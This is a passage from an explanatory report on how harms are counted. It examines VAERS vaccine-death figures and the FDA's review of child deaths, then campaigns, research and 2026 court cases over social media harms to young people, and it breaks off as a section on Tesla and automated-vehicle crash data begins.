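The CDC judged at the time that vaccines had caused nine of the reported American deaths, or about one in 2,200. All nine were from the Johnson & Johnson clotting syndrome. The total number of vaccine deaths was probably higher, because the nine did not include deaths from *myocarditis*, an inflammation of the heart muscle that the mRNA vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna occasionally cause. FactCheck.org's *Unpacking the FDA's Black Friday Vaccine Memo* mentions a Korean study that found 21 deaths from vaccine-related myocarditis among 44 million vaccinated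 people. At that rate, about 130 of the roughly 270 million vaccinated Americans would have died from it. Extrapolating from one country to another is crude, but even 130 is less than 1% of the reported deaths.

Johnson's more interesting argument is that too many of the reported deaths came soon after vaccination, when coincidental deaths should fall fairly evenly over the following weeks. Of 39,077 deaths reported worldwide by late March 2026, 9,329 came within two days of a dose. But a family is much more likely to report a death the morning after a vaccination than one six weeks later. Also, at an ordinary death rate of 0.9% a year, about 33,000 people would die by chance within two days of the American doses. The true number would be lower because people who are about to die seldom get vaccinated, but coincidence could still easily explain 9,329 reports.

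Comparing report counts between vaccines or batches is misleading without the number of doses given. Susan Ellenberg, who oversaw VAERS at the FDA from 1993 to 2004, recalls the National Vaccine Information Center publishing lists of "hot lots", batches with unusually many reports. A batch of 100,000 doses will normally produce more reports than a batch of 3,000, and manufacturers keep batch sizes secret. People made the same mistake when they compared COVID-19 vaccines with older ones. The new vaccines were given to a huge number of people in a short time, starting with the old and ill, under stricter reporting rules and with constant publicity.

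Some of the confusion starts with the system's name. Specialists use "adverse event" for anything bad that happens after a dose, and only "adverse reaction" implies that the vaccine caused it. Most people don't know the difference. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, the parent organisation of FactCheck.org, have proposed renaming it "Vaccination Safety Monitor" or "Vaccination Safety Watch". Either would be clearer, but a new name wouldn't change the reports themselves. In one experiment, reading individual reports lowered people's trust in a vaccine.

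### Where 676,000 deaths came from

Steve Kirsch, a technology entrepreneur and one of the best-known opponents of the COVID-19 vaccines, has put the American death toll at 676,000, or about one death for every 1,000 doses. Dividing by 41, the under-reporting factor that Kirsch and two co-authors worked out in 2021, recovers a starting number close to the count of American death reports:

16,500 reported deaths × 41 = 676,500

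The first number is correct only if the vaccines caused practically all the reported deaths. Kirsch argues that VAERS used to receive no more than a few hundred death reports a year, so nearly all of the thousands that followed must be excess. But no earlier vaccine had been given to most of the country's elderly within a few months, with a legal duty to report any death afterwards. Those two changes would have produced a surge of reports even if the vaccines had caused no deaths.

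The multiplier of 41 comes from rates of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. A study of about 65,000 vaccinated hospital employees in Massachusetts found 16 cases, or 247 per million. Kirsch and his co-authors divided this by a rate of about 6 per million in VAERS to get about 41. The multiplier therefore depends on 16 people, all of whom recovered, whose employers were watching staff closely for reactions. Klein and colleagues found about 5 confirmed cases per million doses in the much larger Vaccine Safety Datalink. If that is the true rate, VAERS missed few or none of the cases, and the multiplier is about 1.

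Kirsch then took a factor for allergic reactions and applied it to deaths. But estimates collected in *What VAERS Can and Can’t Do* show that the chance of an event being reported to VAERS varies greatly. Each multiplier below is 1 divided by the share of events reported.

| Event | Share that reached VAERS | Implied multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polio caused by the oral polio vaccine | 68% | 1.5 |
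| Intussusception after RotaShield | 47% | 2.1 |
| Anaphylaxis, depending on the vaccine | 13–76% | 1.3–7.7 |
| Rash after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine | under 1% | over 100 |

These figures support critics' claim that VAERS misses many cases, including half of those in its most famous success. Nobody has measured what share of deaths after COVID-19 vaccination are reported, and a doctor whose 85-year-old patient dies of a heart attack two weeks after a dose may well not file a report, whatever the rules require. For deaths that a vaccine did cause, a multiplier of 2 or even 8 is believable, but multiplying the CDC's count of nine such deaths by 8 gives only 72.

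Johnson's hundredfold multiplier comes from a different source, a 2010 report for a federal agency in which a team at Harvard Pilgrim Health Care wrote that "fewer than 1% of vaccine adverse events are reported". The team had built software that searched medical records and flagged about 35,000 possible reactions after 1.4 million doses, but the 1% figure appears in the report's background discussion and was not a result of that work. Michael Klompas, who co-wrote the report, told FactCheck.org that the figure includes sore arms, tiredness and other mild effects that nobody needs to report. It is reasonable for rashes, as the table shows, but it can't be used to estimate how many deaths go unreported.

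Kirsch's total also conflicts with other data. In 2021 Stanley Xu and colleagues used Datalink records to compare deaths from causes other than COVID-19 among 6.4 million vaccinated and 4.6 million unvaccinated people. The vaccinated group had about four deaths per 1,000 people a year, a much lower rate than the unvaccinated group. Much of that gap must exist because healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated, so the study can't show that the vaccines were harmless. But Kirsch's rate of one death per 1,000 doses would have meant two extra deaths within months among every 1,000 people who had two doses, which is half a normal year's deaths.

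### Ten children, or seven

In the summer of 2025 Tracy Beth Hoeg, a physician advising the FDA's leaders, reviewed VAERS reports of children who had died after COVID-19 vaccination and concluded that the vaccine had killed some of them. Accounts of her presentation leaked to the press and suggested that staff disagreed. Vinay Prasad, who then headed the FDA's vaccine centre, asked career staff to grade every case.

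On 28 November, Prasad emailed everyone at the centre. In *Deaths in children due to COVID-19 vaccines and CBER's path forward*, Prasad (2025) wrote that staff had counted at least ten children who died "after and because of" COVID-19 vaccination. The ten came from an initial analysis of 96 deaths. He described the grading as conservative and said the real number was higher, partly because filing a VAERS report is so tedious that most people give up. The email gave no details of individual cases. Prasad also wrote that staff who disagreed with its principles could resign.

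The staff dated their review 5 December. Its totals soon leaked to the newsletter Inside Medicine, which reported them in *FDA vaccine chief’s memo cited 10 pediatric Covid-19 vaccine deaths*, and Johnson published the document in May 2026. The reviewers discussed each case as a group and rated it on a six-grade scale from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a drug safety institute in Sweden.

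| Grade | Main criteria | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain | Timing fits, no other explanation, plausible response to stopping the drug | 0 |
| Probable | Timing fits, another cause is unlikely | 2 |
| Possible | Timing fits, but disease or another drug could also explain it | 5 |
| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable, and there is another plausible explanation | 62 |
| Conditional | More data needed or under examination | 0 |
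| Unassessable | Information is insufficient or contradictory | 27 |

The seven "possible" deaths that BioSpace reported were therefore the probable and possible deaths combined. Parts of the document still carry older numbers. Its table of contents lists six possible cases, and an appendix heading lists eight, which, added to the two probable cases, gives Prasad's ten.

One of the probable cases was a healthy seven-year-old boy who developed a fever 12 days after his first Pfizer dose and died two days later. The autopsy found myocarditis, and CDC pathologists tested for several viruses without finding any. The other was a 13-year-old boy who died three days after his second dose, also with myocarditis. The CDC blamed a bacterial infection of the blood. James Gill, a pathologist who had published the case in 2022, replied that the bacteria had grown after death, and the reviewers thought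 he might be right.

The possible cases are harder to judge. A 13-year-old girl died with severe heart inflammation 16 days after her first dose. The CDC found parvovirus B19 in her heart, a common virus that can cause fatal myocarditis but also persists harmlessly in many healthy hearts. A 16-year-old runner who collapsed in a race had an enlarged heart with old scars as well as fresh damage.

The dispute over ten or seven turns on three deaths that staff had first graded probable or possible and then downgraded. They seem to be these:

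- A 15-year-old boy drowned six days after his second dose. The original autopsy named myocarditis as the likeliest reason he lost consciousness in the water. The FDA's reviewers thought an inherited heart disease more likely and graded the case "unlikely".
- A 12-year-old girl died four days after her second dose with an inflamed heart. She had tested positive for COVID-19, and her heart contained parvovirus. The reviewers disagreed at length before settling on "unassessable".
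- An eight-year-old girl died of myocarditis 37 days after her first dose, having fallen ill on day 26. Nobody could obtain the autopsy report, and the reviewers graded her case "unassessable" too.

Hoeg, who ran the FDA's drug centre from December 2025 to May 2026, defended the memo after Johnson released more emails. In *New Information Disclosed* (2026), she points out that an email of 22 November shows career staff had listed ten probable or possible deaths, with no sign that the list was provisional. She asks why staff downgraded three of the deaths after the memo leaked, and whether anyone had pressured them. She also objects to treating parvovirus as an explanation when it is so often found incidentally.

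Hoeg is defending her earlier conclusion, but the email does show that Prasad didn't invent the number. It is weaker support for her suggestion that the count of ten was final, since Prasad's own memo described the analysis as "initial". The evidence that reviewers were under pressure is thin. *FDA Reviewed Autopsies of Children Who Died After COVID Vaccines* quotes a staff member who described finishing the work "while being bombarded with media articles". The article appeared in The Defender, the news outlet of an anti-vaccine group that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. founded. The coverage could have made reviewers timid, or just more careful.

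The bigger error in the memo was the phrase "because of". Prasad counted every probable or possible case as related to the vaccine and then as caused by it. The reviewers had warned that people may misread "possible" as "related", although a "possible" case can have another explanation that is just as likely. *Manufacturing a scandal*, an opinion article from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, adds that keeping five such cases on the list was hardly conservative. That's a good point about the five, but 27 deaths remained unassessable, some with almost no information, including that of a 15-year-old reported to have had heart failure the day after a dose. Prasad could be right that the real number is higher, but we can't tell from the review.

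Some of Prasad's critics also handled the numbers badly. Inside Medicine divided the seven deaths by more than 138 million children's doses and got at most one death per 19.7 million. But those doses were for children under 12, and six of the seven who died were 13 or older. The 138 million figure also counts doses distributed, which must far exceed doses given, because the country has fewer than 50 million children under 12 and most of them never had a COVID-19 vaccine. The reviewers said that nobody could calculate a rate from VAERS.

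Prasad then suggested that vaccine regulation "may have harmed more children than we saved". He argued that no large enough trial had tested whether vaccination prevents severe illness in healthy children, and that vaccinated children catch the virus anyway. Those are reasonable objections to simply comparing deaths from the vaccine with the roughly 2,000 deaths of American children from COVID-19, but they apply equally to Prasad's own suggestion. Other studies of the risks also suggest the opposite. In a French study of patients hospitalized with myocarditis, 0.2% of those who developed it after vaccination died over the next 18 months, compared with 1.3% of those who developed it after COVID-19.

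### What the FDA did with the count

The memo used the ten deaths to justify much broader changes, listed in *Unpacking the FDA's Black Friday Vaccine Memo*. The FDA would stop accepting antibody levels as a stand-in for protection against illness when approving new vaccines or extending old ones to new groups. It would also rewrite its rules for flu vaccines and re-examine the safety of giving several vaccines together. Deaths from myocarditis have no obvious bearing on how to test a flu vaccine. Twelve former FDA commissioners replied in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that companies need antibody studies to update vaccines quickly, and that long trials for each new version would delay better vaccines. The FDA later released a copy of the memo with the planned changes blacked out.

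The staff proposed the narrower step of adding a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind, about fatal myocarditis to the labels of all mRNA COVID-19 vaccines. The labels already mentioned myocarditis but not deaths from it. The staff did not propose changing who should get the vaccines. A meeting on the labels was due on 11 December 2025, but in June 2026 Johnson was still asking whether it had taken place. He also complained that the CDC had meanwhile reportedly agreed to buy about $1.24 billion of Pfizer's vaccine. As far as the public record showed by then, the one measure that followed directly from the case reviews had stalled.

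### Paying doctors to report

Kennedy, who became health secretary in 2025, had relied on VAERS for years as a campaigner. Peter Marks, Prasad's predecessor, has said he left that year partly because he had tried to keep Kennedy from having unlimited access to the database, according to Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*.

In July 2026 Kennedy's department, Health and Human Services (HHS), proposed a table of injuries for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. AMGA (2026), an association of medical groups, explained to its members that officials deciding on compensation would presume the product had caused a listed injury if it began within a set time after a dose. Routine vaccines have had such a table for decades. *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* (Aboulenein, 2026) reports that their compensation programme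 has awarded roughly $5 billion on about 12,300 claims since 1988. The presumption spares injured people from having to prove that a vaccine caused their injury, which is often impossible, but it also means that the number of awards doesn't measure how many injuries the vaccines caused.

A larger initiative followed on 8 October. HHS (2026) described its aim as improving how the government identifies, documents, investigates and responds to health problems after vaccination. It has four parts:

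- a clinic at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, to treat and study people who report such problems;
- a proposal to pay doctors for reporting suspected injuries to VAERS;
- a requirement that electronic health records capture vaccine-related adverse events;
- an update of VAERS that will let people file reports from a phone.

People who fell ill after a vaccine have some reason to want the clinic. NIH doctors began seeing such patients in early 2021, and Johnson says officials asked the patients to keep quiet about it. He also says the promised study never appeared, but the doctors posted a preliminary paper on 23 patients in 2022. David Gorski, a surgeon and longtime critic of the anti-vaccine movement, doubts that the new clinic is serious. He writes in *RFK Jr. is definitely coming for your vaccines (part 12)* (2026) that HHS announced the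 clinic without a budget, structure or leadership.

Jake Scott, a physician, makes a more general criticism in CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*. He is happy for VAERS to become easier to use, but objects that the clinic and the payments collect people's beliefs about what harmed them without checking whether those beliefs are correct. The number of recorded injuries will therefore rise even if vaccines injure no more people than before.

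The payments address the complaint about under-reporting that Kirsch, Johnson and Prasad have all made, and a busy doctor may need some incentive to fill in the form. But they will also make it hard to compare reports from before and after the payments start. If reports double, nobody will be able to tell from VAERS whether vaccines have become more dangerous or doctors are just reporting more often. The change to electronic records could be more useful if the records cover unvaccinated patients in the same detail, because researchers could then compare the two groups.

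## Campaigns that document social media harms

No government keeps a register of people whom social media has harmed. A death certificate for a suicide records how the person died, but nobody has to record which apps they used or what they were shown. The companies hold that information and rarely share it. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*, which presents a *Science* article by Nathan Matias and Amy Orben, explains that outsiders can therefore easily doubt people who report a harm, and that researchers without the data struggle to reproduce the problem.

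Campaigners have built substitutes, but they count different things: studies, names, lawsuits and videos.

### Studies, names and lawsuits

The *Ledger of Harms* (2021) groups research findings under eight headings, from children's health to elections. Its publisher, the Center for Humane Technology, is a non-profit led by a former Google designer. The ledger's stated goal is to list "compelling studies and articles that show clear effects", by "relatively unbiased researchers and writers". Studies that tested for harm and found none are therefore excluded, so a reader who sees ten studies on a subject can't tell whether researchers ran ten or fifty.

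The entries range from randomised experiments to the news that Steve Jobs limited his children's screen time. Many leave out the size of the effect. According to one, a month away from Facebook produced a "significant improvement in emotional well-being" among more than 1,600 American adults. "Significant" here means only that chance is an unlikely explanation. Hunt Allcott and colleagues, who ran the experiment, estimated the improvement at about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from 50th to about 46th place among 100 people ranked from happiest to least happy.

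In *New CHT Project & Feedback Request*, a post on the organisation's forum, a staff member named Lydia announced the first version of the ledger and asked for suggestions. One member replied that suggestions disappeared into a "black box" and proposed building the ledger in the open. Staff said they might consider it for a future version. The last update is from June 2021.

Bereaved parents keep lists of young people whose deaths they link to social media. In June 2026 they set up placards beside the US Capitol for 272 children and young adults who died of what "their families call social media-related causes", according to News From The States. A year earlier there had been 245. Kristin Bride and Amy Neville, whose sons died on the same day in 2020, founded the memorial. According to California Insider's *245 Child Deaths Mourned, Social Media Reform Urged*, Carson Bride, 16, took his own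 life after online bullying, and Alexander Neville, 14, died of fentanyl poisoning from a drug he had bought through Snapchat.

Deaths are attributed to social media based on the family's belief. Global News' *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle call for more child protection on social media* describes a similar memorial in New York in much the same way. The families may often be right. If a stranger on Instagram blackmails a boy who dies hours later, the boy would very probably have lived without that contact. If a girl became depressed over three years of scrolling, it is much harder to tell whether she would have become depressed without it.

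The rise from 245 to 272 can't show whether such deaths are becoming more common, because organisers add a name when a family joins, and the deaths occurred in many different years. The total also can't be used to estimate how many such deaths there are. Roughly 2,500 Americans aged 10 to 19 die by suicide each year, and nearly all of them will have used social media shortly beforehand. A tracker that counted any death soon after social media use would include almost all of them. The parents' list is far shorter because most bereaved families never contact the organisers. Some of those who do would be listed even though social media didn't cause the death.

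Bogard (2026), whose son Mason died after trying a "choking game" from a video trend, told a Senate committee that she had heard of more than 100 other such deaths since his. CDC researchers who searched news reports found 82 probable deaths from the game between 1995 and 2007, when few children had social media. Some of the deaths Bogard knows of might therefore have happened anyway, although an algorithm that shows the game to children who never looked for it could easily have added to the number.

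Some lists are even looser, such as the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Track record of online harm*, a running list of news stories. It includes a fine for Reddit over children's privacy and, nearby, a survey that found most American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok daily.

Lawsuit totals are a less solid measure of harm than they appear. By May 2026 about 1,200 American school districts had sued social media companies, Fortune (2026) reported, and there are thousands of suits in all. But a district counts as one plaintiff whether it has 2,000 pupils or 200,000, and totals rise when law firms advertise or a plaintiff wins. Settlements also stop courts from testing the claims. The first district due for trial, in rural Kentucky, sought more than $60 million for a 15-year mental health programme, and all four companies it had sued settled within a week.

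### Test accounts, and X's lawsuit over scraping

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British-American campaign group, counts harmful content instead of injured people. For *Deadly by Design* (2022), its researchers opened eight TikTok accounts in four countries, all posing as 13-year-olds. Half the accounts had usernames that hinted at worry about weight. The researchers watched each account's recommended videos for 30 minutes, pausing on and liking any about body image or mental health.

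TikTok recommended content about suicide within 2.6 minutes on one account and content about eating disorders within eight minutes on another. On average, it showed the accounts a video about body image or mental health every 39 seconds. Accounts with worrying usernames got 12 times as many videos about self-harm and suicide as the others.

This method avoids two of the problems with the parents' lists. The researchers know the exposure because they recorded every video, and anyone can repeat the test. But eight accounts are very few, and the results depend heavily on how the researchers posing as children use them. TikTok objected that real people don't use the app that way and, more seriously, that CCDH had counted videos about recovery along with videos that encouraged harm. In 2025 the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, found that 97% of the Instagram videos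 recommended to an account posing as a 15-year-old girl were harmful, but the account had already engaged with posts about suicide and self-harm. The figure may be a fair guide to what a girl who already engages with such posts sees, but not to what most girls see. Neither test can show whether the videos hurt anyone.

Researchers who collect such data usually have to break the platforms' rules, which forbid false identities and *scraping*, the automated copying of posts. X, formerly Twitter, sued CCDH over scraping in July 2023. The dispute concerned reports about hate speech and disinformation on X, not tests with teenage accounts. Kolodny reports in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out* that X accused the group of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers.

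X sued for breach of its terms of service and asked for the advertising money it had lost. It did not sue for defamation, which would have meant proving the reports false. A federal judge, Charles Breyer, dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, had argued in a supporting brief that companies should not be able to use contract claims this way.

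The ruling protects researchers less than its language suggests. Breyer objected that X's losses came from what CCDH had published, not from the scraping itself, so a company that could show scraping had damaged its servers might do better. X appealed. In December 2025 the US State Department tried to bar CCDH's head, Imran Ahmed, from the country, accusing him and four Europeans of pressing American platforms to censor. A judge temporarily blocked his detention. The European Union, by contrast, requires large platforms to give researchers access to data under its Digital Services Act. That same December, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

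### What a coroner decided about Molly Russell

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old Londoner, died in November 2017. At her inquest in September 2022, the coroner, Andrew Walker, had evidence that no memorial list contains. In her last six months, Molly had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 Instagram posts, about 2,100 of which concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Executives had to answer questions about this material. STV News' *Schoolgirl Molly Russell died from 'negative effects of online content'* reports that Meta's witness said she believed that posts the family thought encouraged suicide were safe, while Pinterest's witness admitted that its site was "not safe" when Molly used it.

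The Inverness Courier's *Molly Russell inquest* prints Walker's conclusion in full. He found that Molly already had a depressive illness and that the platforms' algorithms had caused "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some of which she had not asked for. Some of it romanticised self-harm, and some discouraged her from talking to people who might have helped. He thought this material had likely "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way". He concluded that Molly had died from "an act of self-harm" while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content".

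"More than minimal" is a low threshold. Walker did not say that the content was the main cause, or that Molly would have lived without it. English law also bars coroners from deciding whether anyone is legally liable. In *Molly Russell's family call for urgent changes to online safety*, a statement from their lawyers, Leigh Day, the family goes further than Walker did, saying that tech platforms had been "formally held responsible for the death of a child".

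Still, this was a real causality assessment. Walker had the content, the medical background and witnesses from the companies, which is far more than reviewers of most VAERS reports get. If coroners had examined a few hundred deaths this closely, someone could build a respectable count from their findings.

Nobody could build a tally of deaths linked to social media from what coroners publish now. After an inquest, a coroner may send a *prevention of future deaths report* to anyone who could act on the lessons. Walker, the coroner in the Molly Russell case, sent his to the government, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter. The Office for National Statistics found only 164 such reports about suicides for 2021 and 2022, when England and Wales registered around 5,000 suicides a year. The labels on published reports can also mislead. Walker avoided the word "suicide" in his conclusion, but the official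 index entry, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Molly Russell* (2022), files the case under it.

### Haidt, Odgers and the size of the effect

Researchers have argued since about 2017 over whether social media explains the rise in depression among teenagers, especially girls, that began in many countries in the early 2010s. The best-known researchers who think it does, the American psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, began publishing their evidence in 2019 as open online documents, sorted by type of study, and invited critics to add to them. These collections are much fairer than the *Ledger of Harms* because they include studies that found no effect. But readers tend to count the studies on each side, which gives a survey of 200 students the same weight as an experiment on 20,000 people.

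Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, psychologists then both at Oxford, published the most influential counter-evidence in 2019, using three surveys of 355,358 American and British teenagers in total. Researchers can analyse such data in thousands of defensible ways, depending on which questions they use to measure well-being and technology use and which other factors they adjust for. Orben and Przybylski ran the plausible combinations and reported the median result, so that nobody could accuse them of picking a convenient one. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. In one of the surveys, wearing glasses was more strongly linked to lower well-being than technology use was.

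Twenge and Haidt replied that the average hid the problem, because it combined boys with girls and television with social media. For girls and social media alone they put the correlation at roughly 0.15 to 0.20. The two sides were further apart in their language than in their numbers:

share of variation explained = correlation²

A factor that explains 0.4% of the variation in depression has a correlation with it of about 0.06, and a correlation of 0.20 explains 4%. A factor can explain a small percentage of the variation even when the difference in risk is large. Suppose one girl in ten is a heavy user, and 25% of heavy users are depressed, compared with 10% of other girls. Heavy users are two and a half times as likely to be depressed, but heavy use explains only 2% of the variation.

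None of this shows the direction of causation. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, raised this problem in a *Nature* review of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* (2024). The book claims that technology is rewiring children's brains and causing an epidemic of mental illness, which she said was "not supported by science". She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and found small, mixed or no associations, and that teenagers who are already unhappy may use social media more.

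Haidt answered that he had experiments as well as correlations, and that no other explanation fitted the timing in so many countries. The experiments are the better argument, because many things changed in the early 2010s, and a rise in recorded depression can also reflect more screening and more willingness to talk about it.

Evidence on the direction of causation has since improved. Christopher Ferguson (2024) combined the results of earlier experiments, and Allcott and a larger team (2025) ran two very large new ones with Meta's cooperation. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) and Qiqi Cheng and colleagues (2025) followed children over several years.

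| Study | Design | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ferguson | 27 experiments combined | Cutting use improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, which could be chance |
| Allcott and colleagues | About 35,000 US adults, paid to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks or for one | Six weeks off improved mood by 0.06 (Facebook) and 0.04 (Instagram) standard deviations |
| Nagata and colleagues | Nearly 12,000 US children, from age 9–10, over three years | When a child's use rose, depressive symptoms tended to be slightly higher a year later; symptoms did not predict later use |
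| Cheng and colleagues | About 25,000 pupils aged 11–14 in Greater Manchester, over three years | Heavier use did not predict later anxiety or depression |

Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that Ferguson had combined breaks of a day, when people may just miss their phones, with breaks of several weeks. Allcott's team used longer breaks and found about the same small benefit, with signs of a bigger one for women under 25 who left Instagram. Their study is the best evidence that the platforms have some effect on mood, but its subjects were adults who knew they had quit, and it took place in the weeks before a presidential election. The two studies of children contradict each other, and neither can rule out that something else in a child's life changed both phone use and mood.

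Haidt's most interesting objection, which applies to every experiment of this kind, is that a girl who quits Instagram alone may become lonely if all her friends are still on it, while quitting together might help them all. Orben is co-leading a trial in Bradford, England, planned for autumn 2026, that should test this directly by limiting social media use for whole year groups of pupils and not just for individuals.

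Mansfield (2025), in a review for a *Lancet* journal, warns that research on social media easily slips into blaming one technology while neglecting the rest of a young person's life. That warning seems to apply to the claim that social media caused most of the rise in teenage depression, which the evidence doesn't support. But that doesn't make the harm trivial. If 10% of teenagers are depressed and everyone's mood gets worse by 0.06 standard deviations, the share rises to about 11%. Among 20 million American teenagers, that means about 220,000 more depressed people, and no doctor could identify them. This is only an illustration, because it applies a result from adults to teenagers and assumes the effect is the same for everyone. A small average effect is also compatible with severe harm to a few people, and nothing in these studies contradicts what Walker found about Molly Russell.

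### What lawmakers relied on

**United Kingdom.** Individual cases contributed most to the Online Safety Act of 2023. Molly's father, Ian Russell, first spoke publicly about her death in January 2019, and ministers published their plan for a law that April. They introduced the bill in March 2022, six months before the inquest concluded, so the inquest didn't prompt the law, much as General Motors' spying on Nader didn't prompt the American car safety acts. The inquest probably helped protect the bill's provisions for children while ministers weakened those for adults. England's Children's Commissioner, who represents children's interests, credits the Russells with having "shifted public understanding of online harm".

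Since July 2025, platforms have had to keep content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders away from children. The act also lets the regulator, Ofcom, demand a dead child's data from a company on a coroner's behalf, which might lead to more findings as thorough as Walker's. Ellen Roome, whose son Jools died at 14, gathered 126,000 signatures for a petition to give bereaved parents access to their children's accounts. The MP who opened the debate on the petition said the changes so far were "not yet sufficient" (Hansard, 2025). In 2026 the government consulted on a minimum age for social media.

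In the United States, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) began with leaked company research. In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published internal Facebook documents, including a slide that read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". The figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies, and it recorded what they believed about the cause. Meta replied that for each of the other 11 problems on the slide, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Senators cared less about which girls the figure covered than about the company's failure to tell the public about a worrying finding from its own research.

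Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) a few months later, which would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent specified harms to minors. Parents then took over much of the campaign. Fairplay (2024), a children's advocacy group, announced the launch of ParentsSOS, whose website is both a memorial to dead children and an argument for the bill. Two days later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, turned round at a Senate hearing and apologised to families holding photographs. The Senate passed KOSA that July by 91 votes to 3, but House leaders did not bring it to a vote. When they later left it out of an end-of-year package, ParentsSOS called the decision unconscionable. In June 2026, according to Blumenthal, parents were back in Washington asking for a law.

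Australia's law setting a minimum age of 16 for social media relied on a contested reading of the research and on bereaved parents' testimony. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, has said he began work on a state ban after his wife read *The Anxious Generation* and told him to do something. More than 140 academics and other experts signed a letter against a ban, but the federal parliament passed one in November 2024. It took effect on 10 December 2025, with fines of up to A$49.5 million for companies and none for children.

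The Australian government soon produced its own tally, announcing in January 2026 that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many of them must have had several accounts, and some accounts were probably dormant. The figure shows that the companies acted, but surveys are needed to find out how many children stopped using social media and whether they are any happier.

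### The trials of 2026

American courts acted against Meta before Congress did. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Instagram and YouTube liable for harming Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that she had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm. Meta blamed her turbulent home life and pointed out that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with her. The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%.

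This standard resembles Walker's "more than minimal" contribution, but the jury considered a different cause. Walker blamed the content Molly saw. American law shields platforms from liability for what users post, so the judge told the jurors to ignore the content and consider only design features such as endless feeds and autoplay. That distinction is awkward, since few people would scroll for hours through posts that didn't interest them. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies appealed in July, after the judge refused them a new trial.

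A day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). State investigators had posed as children on Meta's platforms and recorded the sexual messages and material they received. These test accounts were central to the case, as were Meta's own documents. In a second phase, a judge found that the company had contributed to a youth mental health crisis and ordered it to pay a further $567 million and change its apps, Good Morning America reported.

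The biggest case grew directly out of the leak. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) traces the states' investigation to the 2021 newspaper reports. The states sued in 2023, arguing that Meta had designed addictive features, lied about their safety and collected young children's data illegally. To prove deception, they needed to show what the company knew, not how many children had been injured, and by then lawyers had obtained much more of its research. Filings unsealed in November 2025 described a 2020 Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta had ended the project, and says its method was flawed.

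The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026, while relatives stood outside with a banner of young people's names. It ended on 26 August, when Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories up to about $17 billion over ten years and the judge approved the deal, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. About 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar terms and paying as much between them.

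Under the settlement described in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, and only a parent can lift either one. Meta must also hide like counts from them, stop notifications during school hours and pay for an independent auditor.

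*Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) collects reactions to the settlement. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's media group, welcomed the protections but would have preferred the trial to continue so that the public could hear more about what Meta knew. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, worries that checking users' ages will mean collecting more data about everyone. Other critics say the states got changes that courts would have struck down as unconstitutional if a legislature had imposed them.

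Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement does not affect the thousands of suits by individuals and school districts, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). In each suit that reaches a jury, the plaintiff will still have to prove that the platforms harmed that particular child or school.

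## Crash counts for Tesla and other automated vehicles

A car with automated features often records whether it was steering itself when it crashed. Trackers of these crashes therefore have much better evidence that the technology was in use than parents do when they link a child's death to an app, although a system that was switched on did not necessarily cause the crash. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, volunteers run a website called Tesla Deaths, and Tesla and Waymo publish crash rates for their own cars. People have chosen among these figures to argue both that Tesla's software is a menace and that it is ten times safer than a human driver.

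Most of the argument is about *Level 2* driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Tesla's Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are Level 2. An *automated driving system* does all the driving, at least in some places or conditions. Waymo's taxis use one to carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

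### What companies must report

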